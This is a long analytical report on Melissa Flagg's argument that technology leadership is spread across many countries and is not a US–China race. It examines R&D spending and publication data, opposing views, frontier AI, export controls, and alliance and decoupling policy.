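# Melissa Flagg on US–China technology competition and the worldwide spread of science

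## Who Melissa Flagg is and what she was responding to

Melissa Flagg is an American science policy researcher and a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for research. Since 2018 she has argued that technology leadership is not a race between the United States and China. About half of the world's research and development (R&D, the work of creating new knowledge and turning it into products or methods) takes place in other countries. She expects that no country will again dominate every field as the United States did after the Second World War.

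She argued against the bilateral-race view, which treats technology leadership as mainly a contest between the United States and China, in *Global R&D and a New Era of Alliances* (2020), a short brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. She objects that this view leaves out too many other countries. She agrees with its supporters that R&D is crucial to national advantage and that China is a serious rival. In a later essay for the University of Pennsylvania, *Technology and National Security*, she describes the US military as being in a "high-tech, near peer competition".

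### Career

Flagg holds a doctorate in pharmaceutical chemistry but has spent most of her career in government science. Between 2001 and 2009 she worked for the Office of Naval Research and the State Department. According to her Department of Defense biography, she led efforts there on technical intelligence (finding out what foreign laboratories can do) and on scientific cooperation with other countries. She later directed the Pentagon's Office of Technical Intelligence, then worked on the MacArthur Foundation's fellowship program.

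On October 26, 2015, she became deputy assistant secretary of defense for research. She oversaw the department's laboratories and its science and technology programs, from basic research to advanced technology development. Part of her job was to develop technologies that would keep US forces superior, so she was partly responsible for a lead that she now thinks the country can't hold everywhere.

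In January 2018 the Center for a New American Security, where she had been an adjunct fellow, announced that she was returning to government to run the Army Research Laboratory's Northeast site in Boston (CNAS, 2018). By 2020 she was a senior fellow at CSET, where she wrote most of her work on this subject. By November 2021, when Kushnir (2021) summarized one of her articles in *Melissa Flagg on revamping the US federal government's R&D strategy*, she was also a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. The Atlantic Council's biography uses the past tense for her last role there, senior advisor.

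Flagg was a visiting fellow at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs center, and then a non-resident senior advisor there for the 2025–26 academic year. Its profile describes her as founder and president of Flagg Consulting, a senior advisor to CSET, and a research fellow at the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, which studies how the Pentagon buys technology.

### Vannevar Bush's 1945 report

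Much of Flagg's writing criticizes an arrangement for funding science that dates from 1945. President Franklin Roosevelt had asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of wartime research, what the government should do for science in peacetime. Bush delivered his answer, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, to Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman. During the war the government had told scientists what to build. Bush wanted it to keep funding science, but to fund basic research (research with no particular use in view), much of it in universities, and to let scientists largely choose the problems. *Innovation as a force for equity*, from the Ford School of Public Policy, describes this as a turn away from missions. The public would benefit indirectly, as discoveries fed applied research, which would then feed industry, medicine and the military. Scholars often call this the pipeline model.

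Congress founded the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Does It Take to Inaugurate a Scientific Golden Age?* (2026) also credits the report with leading to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. That seems to give the report too much credit, since the Eisenhower administration set up DARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik.

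On Flagg's account, the settlement worked because of the United States' position at the time. According to the figures in her Penn essay, the country did 69% of the world's R&D in 1960. By coincidence, the federal government also paid for roughly 69% of that, so it funded nearly half of the world's total. She now puts the US share at just over a quarter and the federal part of it below 22%, which means the federal government funds something like 6% of the world's R&D. It could more or less decide where science went when it funded nearly half, but now it has to know what everyone else is doing.

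Pielke (2020), in *A "Sedative" for Science Policy*, argued that Bush's report has become a political symbol that discourages people from asking whether science delivers the benefits it promised. Flagg and her frequent co-author Paul Harris took a more favorable view of Bush in *How to Lead Innovation in a Changed World*, a 2020 article. They argued that his real legacy was his method of analyzing the research system as it stood and designing institutions to suit it. If they are right, copying those institutions 75 years later ignores what was most valuable in his work.

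The precedent is still influential. In July 2026 the White House published *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) as a successor to Bush's report. In the opening letter, the president's science adviser warns that "global competitors are racing to challenge our leadership".

### Washington, 2018 to 2021

A 2020 bill about China reused Bush's title. Alarm had been building for a couple of years. In January 2018 the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy named long-term competition with China and Russia as its main concern. That November the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage. Prosecutors also used it to charge academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese grants or appointments rather than theft. Several of those cases failed, and the department ended the program in February 2022.

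In May 2020, Senators Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Endless Frontier Act. The bill would add a technology directorate to the NSF, rename the agency to match, and give the directorate $100 billion over five years for ten fields, including artificial intelligence and quantum computing. Another $10 billion would go to regional technology hubs. Flagg and Harris noted the bill's declared aim to "combat China" and thought the country needed a new framework more than a bigger version of the old one.

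The bill never became law under that name. The Senate passed an expanded version in June 2021, the House wrote its own, and what survived the negotiations went into the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. The Act gave the NSF a technology directorate, but authorized about $20 billion for it over five years instead of the proposed $100 billion, within about $81 billion for the whole agency. An authorization only sets out what Congress may spend, and Congress then appropriated much less. For 2024 the NSF received about $9 billion of the more than $15 billion authorized.

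The outlook behind the bill persists and, if anything, has hardened. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that federal research money should go first of all toward "not losing to China", a goal it considers as important as military superiority.

### Her main texts

Flagg's writing on the subject runs from 2018 to the present, with most of it in 2020 and 2021.

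- 2018, with Ivy Estabrooke: an essay in The American Interest on a world "saturated" with trained scientists and engineers.
- 2020: the CSET brief on alliances, in June, and an op-ed on the growth of R&D beyond China.
- 2020, with Paul Harris: the article on Bush's legacy, and *System Re-engineering* (2020), a September brief proposing a new framework for federal R&D policy.
- January 2021, with Zachary Arnold: a CSET brief on protecting research from theft and other improper acquisition.
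- June 2021, with Autumn Toney and Harris: *Research security, collaboration, and the changing map of global R&D*, which uses counts of papers in place of spending.
- Fall 2021, with Arti Garg: *Science Policy From the Ground Up* (2021), on giving local problems and local partners more weight in federal science.
- 2022 or 2023: the Penn essay.
- November 2026: *Getting the Questions Right Is Very, Very Important* (2026), on whether leadership in every field is still feasible.

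The Penn essay most likely dates from 2023. The university labels it an excerpt from Flagg and Harris's September 2020 brief, but it can't have been written in 2020 because Flagg cites the National Security Strategy of October 2022 and mentions the use of Starlink satellites in Ukraine.

CSET's list of her publications also includes *Ending Innovation Tourism* (July 2021), about the many Pentagon offices for bringing private-sector innovation into the military, and *The Policy Playbook* (June 2023), about tensions between the goals of technology policy, such as driving innovation at home and impeding adversaries.

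Many of the ideas in Flagg's later work already appear in the 2018 essay she wrote with Estabrooke. They began with a familiar worry, that private industry had overtaken the government in most cutting-edge fields. They accepted this but suggested that it might be the wrong thing to focus on. They thought global diffusion mattered more, meaning the spread of research money, trained people, tools and published knowledge to many countries. The hard part, as they saw it, was to draw on research from all over the world "without relinquishing control over technologies critical to national security".

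Flagg has written less publicly since 2023, and her November 2026 essay is the main exception. She begins with the default American goal since the Second World War, to lead in science, technology and military power, and soon turns to the water supply. Earlier that year, hackers linked to Iran had broken into the control systems of at least 55 municipal water systems in nine states. They used known weaknesses in equipment that small utilities had bought because they could afford it. Similar attacks had hit New York in 2013 and Pennsylvania in 2023, and neither federal nor state governments had fixed the problem. Flagg writes that Iran did not need to out-innovate the United States, and that taxpayers who had funded eight decades of research on a promise of security did not get that security. The example is a little awkward as evidence about research strategy, since the failures were in maintenance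 and local budgets, but that is partly her point. She treats leadership in all fields at once as a strategy that suited one moment in American history.

There are also interviews with Flagg, most of them older. OODA Loop (2020), a security news site, recorded one in October 2020. In an undated interview, she and the futurist Trond Arne Undheim discussed why the US makes policy as if it were still 1975.

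### How to measure a country's research

Flagg argues from shares of a world total, so a lot hangs on how people count.

The standard measure is the total that companies, governments, universities and charities spend on R&D inside a country's borders. Batson (2023), in *The polarization of global R&D spending*, cautions that this is "not precisely 'science'", because companies spend most of the money. A carmaker's work on a better gearbox counts the same as a physics experiment. Because spending is counted by location, an American company's laboratory in Bangalore adds to India's total. Spending also measures effort, so a wasteful program looks bigger than a thrifty one with the same results.

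Comparing countries then requires a conversion rate. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a Chinese institute spends 70 million yuan in a year. At a market rate of 7 yuan to the dollar, that is $10 million. But salaries and buildings cost less in China, so the institute can do more with its yuan than a laboratory in Boston could do with $10 million. Purchasing power parity is a conversion rate that adjusts for such price differences. At a parity rate of 4 yuan to the dollar, the same budget counts as $17.5 million. Comparisons of global R&D shares usually convert this way, which raises China's measured spending a good deal. The adjustment is rough because statisticians derive the rate from prices across the whole economy, while a laboratory that imports an electron microscope pays roughly the world price.

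The totals also change after they are published. Flagg's 2020 brief drew on data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries whose statistics are the usual source. According to an Axios report that CSET reposted, the brief put the US share of world spending in 2018 at 28% and China's at roughly the same. Later OECD estimates for that year put US spending at $618 billion and China's at $465 billion, about three-quarters as much. Revisions like this usually come from a new conversion rate or survey method and don't reflect any change in the research itself.

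Estimates of the US share of global research spending depend on which countries are counted. The Congressional Research Service, in *Global Research and Development Expenditures*, put the share at about 31% in 2020. Its total covered the OECD's members and a short list of other countries, including Argentina and China but not India or Brazil. Leaving countries out raises the share of every country that remains, including the US, so a figure like this somewhat understates how much research happens elsewhere and, if anything, makes the evidence for Flagg's argument look weaker.

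The main alternative is bibliometric data, which covers the number of research papers, their authors' countries and their citations. Flagg, Toney and Harris used this data in 2021 because it measures output. It misses most corporate research, because companies often don't publish their results. The counts also depend on which journals a database covers, and the big databases favor English. When a paper has authors in several countries, there is no obviously right way to divide the credit among them.

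A raw count also gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one. In *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration*, Toney and Flagg (2021) addressed this problem by examining both impact and output for the ten countries that published the most between 2010 and 2019. Citations are the usual proxy for impact, but they take years to accumulate and partly reflect researchers' habit of citing their compatriots.

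Flagg and Estabrooke cited a study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who traced citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. According to the essay, 80% of the articles were linked to a patent, and more than 60% of the patents were linked to an article. That is some reason to take paper counts seriously as a sign of later technology, although a chain of citations doesn't prove that the inventor needed the paper.

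## Her case that no country will dominate, and the case for a two-country race

Flagg's prediction that no country will dominate again is easily confused with her objection to the idea of a two-country race. Someone could accept the prediction and still think that only two countries are serious contenders. Her evidence that no country will dominate is much stronger than her evidence that there are more than two contenders.

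### A saturated world

In their 2018 essay for The American Interest, Flagg and Estabrooke based their argument mostly on the spread of scientists and research tools. The United States built its postwar lead while its competitors were in ruins and much of the world was too poor to train many scientists. By 2018, at least 43 countries had a strategy for raising their scientific output, and countries like China were encouraging scientists trained in America to come home. The share of international students who studied in the United States had fallen from 28% in 2001 to 19% in 2012. In the "saturated" world they describe, these trained people also have more or less open access to research tools.

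When a laboratory publishes a result, trained people in many countries can read it, repeat it and improve on it. Flagg argues that this makes a lead in applied research harder to protect, and that any country will struggle to build a unique advantage in a new field. This applies to China as much as to the United States, so she doesn't expect China to inherit the old American position.

The argument works better for published science than for manufacturing skill, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Senate subcommittee testimony by ITIF's founder Robert Atkinson, describes the mirrors inside the machines that print computer chips. Their surface may deviate by no more than 50 trillionths of a meter, and one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, makes most of them. Almost none of the many engineers who understand the optics could make such a mirror. Some advantages evidently last even in a saturated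 world, but this one belongs to a German company, so it doesn't fit the picture of a two-country race either.

### The seven-country sum

Flagg (2020) estimated in *Global R&D and a New Era of Alliances* that world R&D spending rose from about $0.7 trillion in 2000 to between $2.0 and $2.2 trillion in 2018. American spending roughly doubled over the same years, but the US share of the total was less than 28%, down from 69% in 1960. China had about 26% and Russia 2%.

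People who see a two-country race take those numbers as evidence that China is catching up with the United States. Flagg instead added up the shares of the United States, Japan, Germany, South Korea, India, France and the United Kingdom, which together did more than half of the world's R&D. In an op-ed on CSET's website, she put their share at over 52% and wrote that 14 countries would account for more than 60% and 20 for two-thirds, though she didn't list the countries in the larger groups. Her original total was slightly inconsistent, since six of the figures were OECD data for 2018, while India's was a 2016 figure from a trade magazine's forecast.

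More recent data allow a cleaner calculation. In *Discovery* (2026), the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US federal agency, gives 2024 R&D spending at purchasing power parity as $1,009 billion for the United States, $234 billion for Japan, $193 billion for Germany, $162 billion for South Korea and $93 billion for France, and 2023 spending as $115 billion for Britain. These six countries total $1,806 billion. India's Department of Science and Technology, in *Research and Development Statistics At a Glance 2025-26* (2026), reports $120.6 billion for the fiscal year 2023–24, which brings the total for all seven to about $1,927 billion.

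Whether that is more than half depends on which world total is used. NCSES uses $3.48 trillion, which covers OECD members and some other economies but apparently not India. The OECD (2026) estimates $3.8 trillion for the whole world. *End of Year Edition* (Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues, 2025), from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, estimates every country's spending, including India's, in 2015 prices.

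| Source of the world total | Six countries, without India | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| NCSES | 51.9% | 53.5% (India added to both sides) |
| OECD | 47.5% | 50.7% |
| Bonaglia and colleagues | 48.0% | 50.7% |

So the claim still holds narrowly, though on the two fuller totals only because of India. The larger groups have fared worse. All 38 OECD members together now account for a little over 60% of the OECD's world total, or roughly 64% with India. Twenty countries can no longer reach two-thirds without China.

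The United States also accounts for just over half of the seven-country total. The other six together spend about $918 billion, somewhat less than China does alone. With the United States included, the group outspends China by nearly two to one.

### Has China passed the United States?

On the usual measure, China narrowly outspent the United States on research and development in 2024, by $1.028 trillion to $1.009 trillion. Hourihan wrote in *It's Official*, an article for the Association of American Universities, that China had "officially crept past" the United States.

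China has caught up with the United States in R&D spending, but nobody can say with confidence which country is ahead, because China's lead is smaller than the uncertainty in the conversion rate. China's 2024 spending was 102% of the American figure at the latest parity rate, about 3.5 yuan to the dollar. The OECD puts it at 90–95% at the 2020 rate of about 4 yuan, and at about half at market exchange rates. Bonaglia and colleagues call the result a near-tie, with China ahead by about half a percent, and that seems the right description. The trend is clearer. According to ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026), Chinese spending has grown by more than 12% a year since 2004 after inflation, over three times the American rate. The OECD is due to publish the first official figures for 2025 in March 2027.

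The near-tie between the United States and China fits Flagg's view that no country will dominate, but the falling share of R&D spending elsewhere fits it less well. In the NCSES series, the two countries together accounted for 44% of world R&D spending in 2000, 47% in 2010 and 59% in 2024. That series omits a number of countries, but a broader one from Bonaglia and colleagues shows a similar rise, from about 41% to about 55%. When Flagg wrote her op-ed, "roughly half" of research spending was outside the two countries. That share is now closer to 45%, or 41% in the NCSES series.

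Most of the share that the United States lost between 1960 and 2000 went to countries other than China, which still had only about 5% in 2000. Since then, China has gained about 25 percentage points, while the United States has lost 10, the European Union 6 and Japan nearly 8. Measured by share, global diffusion therefore describes the late twentieth century better than the years since 2000.

One reply is that spending outside the two countries more than doubled in real terms between 2000 and 2024, on the broader series. Turkey's rose from $4.5 billion to $43.2 billion, and Indonesia's grew more than twelvefold. The saturation argument needs many countries to be good enough to copy and improve on others' work, and they can become good enough while their share of the total shrinks. But then the seven-country sum isn't really evidence for saturation. The two arguments support different conclusions,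 and only the saturation argument has held up without being disputed.

### Counting papers instead of money

For their June 2021 brief, Flagg, Toney and Harris took papers from 1999 to 2019 in Scopus, a large database of research publications, and grouped them into fields by which papers cited one another. They assigned each field to whichever country, or the EU, had produced the most papers in it. The United States lost fields over the two decades, as expected, but to the EU as well as to China. CSET's *A new look at the international distribution of research* gives condensed-matter physics and psychiatry as examples of European gains. In Axios' *A new world order for science* (2021), Flagg concluded that the world on which the defense and intelligence communities had built their strategies "is gone".

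The European result depends on treating 27 countries as one. That is reasonable for some purposes, since the EU has a common research budget, but member states run most of their own science policy. In a companion brief from the same month, *Comparing the United States' and China's Leading Roles*, Toney and Flagg (2021) counted every country separately. They sorted nearly 105 million publications into 126,915 small clusters, then merged the clusters into 250 districts and again into 25 broad regions.

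| Level | US leads | China leads | Another country leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 regions | 11 | 14 | 0 |
| 250 districts | 122 | 127 | 1 (India) |
| 126,915 clusters | 46,837 | 36,125 | 42,526 |

When research is grouped into broad fields, only the United States and China lead, but other countries lead a third of the small clusters. Toney and Flagg concluded that "specificity matters" and that the United States should look for partners in those clusters. That's a sensible use of the data. Someone interested in a particular class of materials should find out who is good at it, and that may well be a group in Korea or Italy.

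It's weaker as evidence about national power. The average cluster has only about 830 papers, so a single strong institute can put its country in the lead, and the "rest of the world" column pools 135 countries that have little in common. The leader's share of a region never exceeded 32%, so the map shows two dominant countries partly because each region is colored for its leader alone.

NCSES warns about paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fraudulent articles and whose output reportedly doubles every year and a half. But filtering for quality mostly doesn't shrink China's lead or restore a more varied picture. ITIF's *In 2022, China Produced Over 35 Percent of Publications* (2026) covers only top-tier journals, where China had over 35% of publications and the United States and the EU had about 25% each. American papers still do better individually. The National Science Board's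 *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) finds that US authors write a disproportionate share of the most cited 1%. The EU stays in contention on the journal measure, but again only as a bloc.

The latest raw publication counts fit Flagg's case better than the spending data do. In 2024, China published 31% of the world's science and engineering papers and the United States 12%, so well over half came from other countries.

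### Why only two countries might count

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth, doesn't write about research budgets, but her work is the most serious challenge to the idea that many middling countries can matter collectively. *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025), her article in Foreign Affairs, condenses a longer study, *Back to Bipolarity* (2024). Lind began with a list of the great powers since 1820, compiled with help from historians and political scientists, and looked for measurements that would reproduce it. GDP worked well, as did GDP multiplied by GDP per person, which captures wealth as well as size.

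The typical great power was much weaker than the leading state. The median great power had 27% of the leader's GDP, and the middle half had between 17% and 45%. The Soviet Union peaked at 44% of American GDP but was still dangerous enough to preoccupy Washington for decades. China's GDP, presumably at purchasing power parity, is 130% of America's. Its military spending is 32% of the US level, compared with 100% for the Soviet Union, but China spends only about 2% of its GDP on defense and could spend much more.

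No other country meets both the economic and the military standards for a great power. Germany and Japan are rich but have invested too little in their armed forces. Lind takes Russia's failure to defeat Ukraine as a sign that it falls short, and India may qualify one day. Lind grants that middle powers' share of world GDP grew from about 15% in 1990 to 30% in 2022. This growth closely resembles the diffusion Flagg describes, but Lind answers that influence within a region doesn't make a country a great power.

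Japan spends 23% of what China does on R&D, Germany 19%, South Korea 16% and India 12%. By Lind's test, Japan and Germany would fall just inside the normal range, and the EU, at 60%, would be far above it. The range is based on GDP, so it is only a rough guide to research spending. Still, the comparison suggests that research is somewhat less bipolar than military power, and that a lot depends on whether Europe counts as one country.

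Atkinson objects on different grounds. He argues that power comes from production, and that research matters because it feeds production. In advanced industries, a company spends billions before it sells its first aircraft or chip. Each further sale lowers the average cost and pays for the next round of R&D, so a company that loses its market soon loses its ability to innovate. A country could therefore publish excellent research and still lose its advanced industries and the power that comes from them.

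According to Atkinson, China leads production in seven of ten advanced industries. He also cites an assessment of ten industries that found China had matched or passed the United States in innovation in only two, nuclear power and electric vehicles (including batteries). If both are right, a country can dominate manufacturing well before it leads in invention, and research shares would be a late warning. Company spending is also shifting in China's favor. ITIF's *Tracking R&D Leadership* (2026), which adjusts for the size of each economy, reports that American firms out-invested Chinese ones in eight of nine advanced sectors in 2014 but had lost the lead in four by 2024.

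But production is also spread well beyond the two countries. In industries that depend heavily on knowledge and technology, including services, the United States produced 28% of world output in 2024 and China 25%, according to the National Science Board. Nearly half came from elsewhere, including 18% from the EU. Germany's exports of manufactured goods from these industries, at $1.1 trillion, almost equal those of the United States. Flagg could have supported her case with production data about as well as with research data.

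Atkinson wouldn't necessarily object. He told the senators that the United States can't hope to succeed without allies, and that losing the chip industry to South Korea would hurt America but be survivable. He describes a two-country race because he sees China as the only adversary among America's competitors. Flagg, who calls China a serious rival, doesn't dispute most of this view of the threat. She objects when people conclude that, because China is the main rival, the United States should measure itself mainly against China.

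### What a sum of budgets can do

Lind's objection is harder to answer. A single state can tax, conscript, subsidize and forbid, but seven states with 51% of the world's R&D can do these things as a group only if they agree to, and the percentage doesn't indicate whether they would.

Partner governments also don't direct much of this money, since businesses carry out 73% of R&D in OECD countries. Motor vehicles take 34% of business R&D in Germany and 28% in Japan, while computers, electronics and optics take 49% in South Korea. Developing a better German gearbox adds to Flagg's total but does little for anyone's security. Chinese R&D is mostly business-financed too, though Beijing has more ways to pressure companies. The specialization does help Flagg's case in one respect. Because the partners don't all do smaller versions of what America does, their spending duplicates less of it, and some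 of them have skills that the United States would find hard to replace.

So the seven-country sum is best read as an upper limit. It is good evidence that China can't outspend everyone else combined, but it does little to show that the other countries form a single competitor.

### Frontier AI

Artificial intelligence is a hard case for Flagg's argument, because the leading models come from American and Chinese firms. Her main writings on global R&D don't test the argument against AI, so the test that follows is this report's own.

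She came nearest in the 2021 companion brief, in which Toney and Flagg looked closely at one computer science region. The United States led five of its ten districts and China led the other five. China's districts leaned toward applied topics, including natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. The United States was strong in areas like discrete mathematics and software engineering. A forecast based on those counts would have put China ahead in language models by now, but American firms are ahead.

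Published AI research is spread across countries much as Flagg would predict. By Atkinson's figures, China produced 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024 and the United States 7.3%, so three-quarters came from other countries. Weighted by citations, other countries' share is still two-thirds. The field is narrower among highly cited AI publications, where one count gives the United States 46 and China 41. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition Through Research Output* cautions that each country's share of highly cited AI work changes with the cutoff, and that a notable part of this work is joint US–Chinese research.

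The ability to build a frontier model has not spread with the knowledge, so the other half of the saturation argument, open access to tools, fails. American businesses spent $65 billion on AI R&D in 2023, about 70% of what France spends on all R&D. According to the National Science Board, firms based in the United States also took 60% of the world's venture capital in 2024, and Chinese firms took 12%. Atkinson reports that China attracted almost twice as much venture capital as the United States in 2025, in dollars, but the two sources' figures almost certainly measure different things. A brilliant team in Lyon can read the papers but can't get that kind of money.

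Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, warn that competition between the two countries could leave most others behind. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, is closer to part of Flagg's case because it argues that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance, but it still focuses on those two countries. On this evidence, Flagg is right that one country is unlikely to have AI to itself, but wrong that focusing on the US and China leaves out too much when the subject is AI models themselves.

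The hardware is different, because training a model takes advanced chips, and the machines that print those chips need the German mirrors. Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, and computers, electronics and optics account for 79% of its business R&D. It wasn't among Flagg's seven countries, and its total R&D spending is $77 billion, about 2% of the world's. Taiwan would be well down a list of partners ranked by spending, but in AI it may be the one the United States can least do without.

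## What she wants from Washington and its allies

By 2020, US officials were responding to China's rise by restricting research ties with the country, mostly by pressuring universities, and members of Congress wanted to spend more on research at home. Both responses are technonationalism, policy that treats technology as a national possession to build at home and keep from rivals. Flagg and Harris take the threats seriously but think the Endless Frontier Act relied too much on federal money and focused too much on China.

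The federal government funded 22% of US R&D in 2018, while industry funded 70%. The bill's $100 billion over five years would have added $20 billion a year to national R&D spending of about $550 billion. If nothing else had changed, the federal share would have risen to about 25%. These figures support Flagg and Harris's claim, in the shorter article that CSET republished, that industry would probably remain the main funder even after a large federal increase.

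The bill is larger relative to the country's spending on basic research alone, which was $86 billion in 2015. Federal agencies provided 44% of that. A share below half can still be the largest, so this figure doesn't establish Flagg and Harris's inference that the government was no longer the largest funder. The White House's successor to Bush's report (Kratsios 2026, in *Science*) shows that business has only recently come to rival the federal government as a funder of basic research. The government still has a lot of influence over early research, which the 22% figure doesn't reflect.

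Events after the bill became part of the CHIPS and Science Act support them better. According to ITIF, the NSF's new technology directorate received 8.9% of the agency's funding in 2023 and 6.8% in 2024. Atkinson blames universities, which lobbied for most of the money to go to the usual grants for individual professors. If he is right, the new money Congress gave the NSF went mostly to the kind of work the agency already funded.

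### A broker as well as a funder

Flagg and Harris propose starting from a simple matrix. Its six columns are the actors: the federal government, state and local governments, industry, philanthropy, universities and international partners. Its four rows are the inputs: funding, human capital (trained people), infrastructure, and policy and regulation. The Endless Frontier Act was mostly about one of these 24 cells, although its regional technology hubs would have involved a few more.

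The matrix is meant to show what else has to change for more funding to be effective. If Congress doubles funding for a fashionable field that has too few engineers, laboratories poach staff from one another and much of the money goes into higher salaries. Someone who looked only at the federal funding cell would miss this problem, because universities and states train engineers, companies' hiring influences what students choose to study, and many engineers come from abroad.

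Flagg and Harris want the government to keep funding research and also to act as a broker. Their main example is defense. The Pentagon used to be the leading customer for advanced technology, but Amazon, Apple, Google, Intel and Microsoft now spend far more on R&D than the big defense contractors. They suggest that the government bring companies together around open architectures, which are systems with published interfaces, so that one company's sensor can work with another's software. In her 2020 op-ed for CSET, Flagg imagined domestic consortia in which the government "sometimes leads, sometimes follows and sometimes simply watches", but she didn't say how it should choose among these roles. Flagg and Garg (2021) see another obstacle in the small number of program managers in Washington who still decide which questions get federal money, even though American research has become decentralized.

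A broker has to know what everyone is doing, so Flagg and Harris want the government to support a service that scans research around the world in real time, using open sources. Federal agencies, states, companies and universities could use the results to find partners, avoid duplicating foreign work and see where competitors are ahead.

This seems like one of her best ideas, and it would cost little compared with a new research program. But it would miss most corporate work, and China is making its own research harder to see. Atkinson reports that China has cut off foreign access to some of its publications, while Chinese researchers can search more than 300 million foreign articles through a national database.

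Atkinson objects to the broader approach because he thinks the government needs a mission. He wants federal research funding to rise by about $93 billion a year within five years, and the new money to go to industries that matter to national power. He argues that when a country funds basic research, most of the benefits go to other countries, because anyone can read the results. Other governments target their money more carefully. South Korea's government devotes 29% of its R&D spending to industrial technology, compared with 1% for the US government.

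The matrix doesn't give an agency a reason to turn proposals down, as a mission would. Flagg and Harris say that Washington must know what it hopes to achieve, but they leave the goals to a later White House framework. That is a little disappointing from people who admire Vannevar Bush for choosing a few interventions. Then again, "not losing to China" is a less specific goal than it seems. Atkinson's list of important industries includes aircraft, drugs, chemicals, chips, displays and machine tools, and he'd like research on steel too, so somebody still has to choose among them.

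### Alliances built on research

Flagg wants alliances that go beyond defense treaties. In the op-ed she describes coalitions of like-minded countries, her term for democracies with large research systems that could be US partners. The coalitions would protect shared supply chains, make it easier for technical workers to move between members, and set technical standards together. She doesn't say which of these should come first. Writing with Harris, she adds that one template won't suit every partner, and that Washington should "aggressively remove barriers", including unhelpful export controls.

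Allies probably complain about the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) more than any other barrier. An American company usually needs a State Department license to send military equipment or technical data abroad, even to a close ally. The restriction still applies after export. If an Australian company builds an American part into a sonar system and wants to sell the system to Norway, it needs American permission again. This gives allied companies a reason to avoid American parts.

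*Forging an Alliance Innovation Base* (Kliman, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2020) proposed an "ITAR Free Zone" for allies that meet set standards for protecting technology. The Center for a New American Security published the report with funding from the Japanese government in March 2020, three months before Flagg's brief on alliances.

AUKUS, the security partnership Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, now has something close to this. Since September 2024, approved companies and institutions in the three countries have been able to exchange many defense items without an ITAR license. An exclusion list keeps some of the most sensitive technologies under the old rules.

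Australia, Britain and the United States took three years to ease export controls among themselves under AUKUS, even though they already shared intelligence. The State Department first had to certify that Australian and British export controls were comparable to American ones. In 2024, Australia passed a law that made it a crime to share certain controlled technology with people from many other countries without a permit. The three partners thus eased exchange among themselves partly by restricting what they share with others. Flagg wants freer exchange with allies and continued links to everyone else, and AUKUS suggests that these goals can conflict.

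### What decoupling would cost the partners

Decoupling from China means deliberately cutting research, trade or technology ties with it. Flagg and Harris think total decoupling would be counterproductive. The United States would lose access to much of the world's knowledge and talent, while other countries would keep using it. They also doubt that every ally would agree to cut ties.

In a paper for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, Simon and Wagner (2025) add that American policy rests on an outdated belief that China succeeds only by imitation or theft. If China now leads in some fields, cutting ties with it means losing access to original work.

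In a June 2021 brief, Flagg, Toney and Harris concluded that decoupling from China in key fields could hurt America's Five Eyes partners far more than the United States or the EU. The Five Eyes are an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The brief measured each country's collaboration rate, the share of its papers with authors in more than one country, and Britain, Australia and Canada were near the top. According to CSET, these three partners greatly increased their collaboration over the previous two decades, while China's rate stayed nearly flat.

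Size explains part of this. Suppose Australian and Chinese researchers write 10,000 papers together in a year, while Australia publishes 100,000 papers and China 800,000. The joint papers are 10% of Australia's output but only 1.25% of China's. If both governments ended the work, Australia would lose eight times as large a share of its research as China would.

The overall rate is only a rough guide to what a country would lose by decoupling from China, though. An Australian paper with a co-author in Boston raises Australia's rate as much as one with a co-author in Beijing, but decoupling wouldn't affect the Boston paper. The rate also depends on whether the EU counts as one country. It does in the brief's maps of research fields, so a French–German paper is domestic and the EU looks less dependent on foreign co-authors than its members are.

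Losing joint papers could also lower the quality of the remaining research. Toney and Flagg found that papers with authors from four or more countries generally get more citations than those with authors from two or three. That doesn't prove that collaboration improves research, since big projects attract both attention and foreign partners.

These findings only slightly weaken Flagg's 2020 argument that the United States can draw on its allies' research as well as its own. Of the three partners with high rates, only Britain was among the seven countries whose R&D spending she added up, and it accounts for about 6% of the total. Because companies do most R&D, a drop in joint university papers wouldn't reduce that total much either.

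The damage is greater to any plan to use the allies' combined research to isolate China, because the United States would be asking its closest partners to give up some of the research that makes them valuable partners. *Innovation with Allies*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes pooling the strengths of the Five Eyes and counts their top universities together. Flagg expects decoupling to hurt those countries most.

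Some partners have reduced their ties anyway. According to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Canberra think tank ASPI, funding from Australia's main research funder for projects with China-based collaborators fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. British collaboration with China stopped growing around 2021 but hasn't clearly fallen. Australia has gone further than Flagg and Harris's doubts might suggest, though a cut in one kind of grant is far from total decoupling.

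### Partners with their own interests

Kliman and colleagues studied Japan, Australia, Israel and Norway, partly because these countries' views of China differ so much. They found that some US allies regard China almost entirely as an economic opportunity. Others share American concerns but fear that Beijing will retaliate. Most would rather spend their research and defense budgets at home. American demands for restrictions make front-page news in allied countries, while joint research goes mostly unnoticed.

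They proposed rewarding cooperation with tangible benefits, such as joint investment funds, shared military test facilities and easier access to the American market. They also wanted projects with a narrow purpose, so that countries could work together without agreeing about China in general. Flagg says less about what an ally would get in return, and her proposals would be stronger if they included benefits like these.

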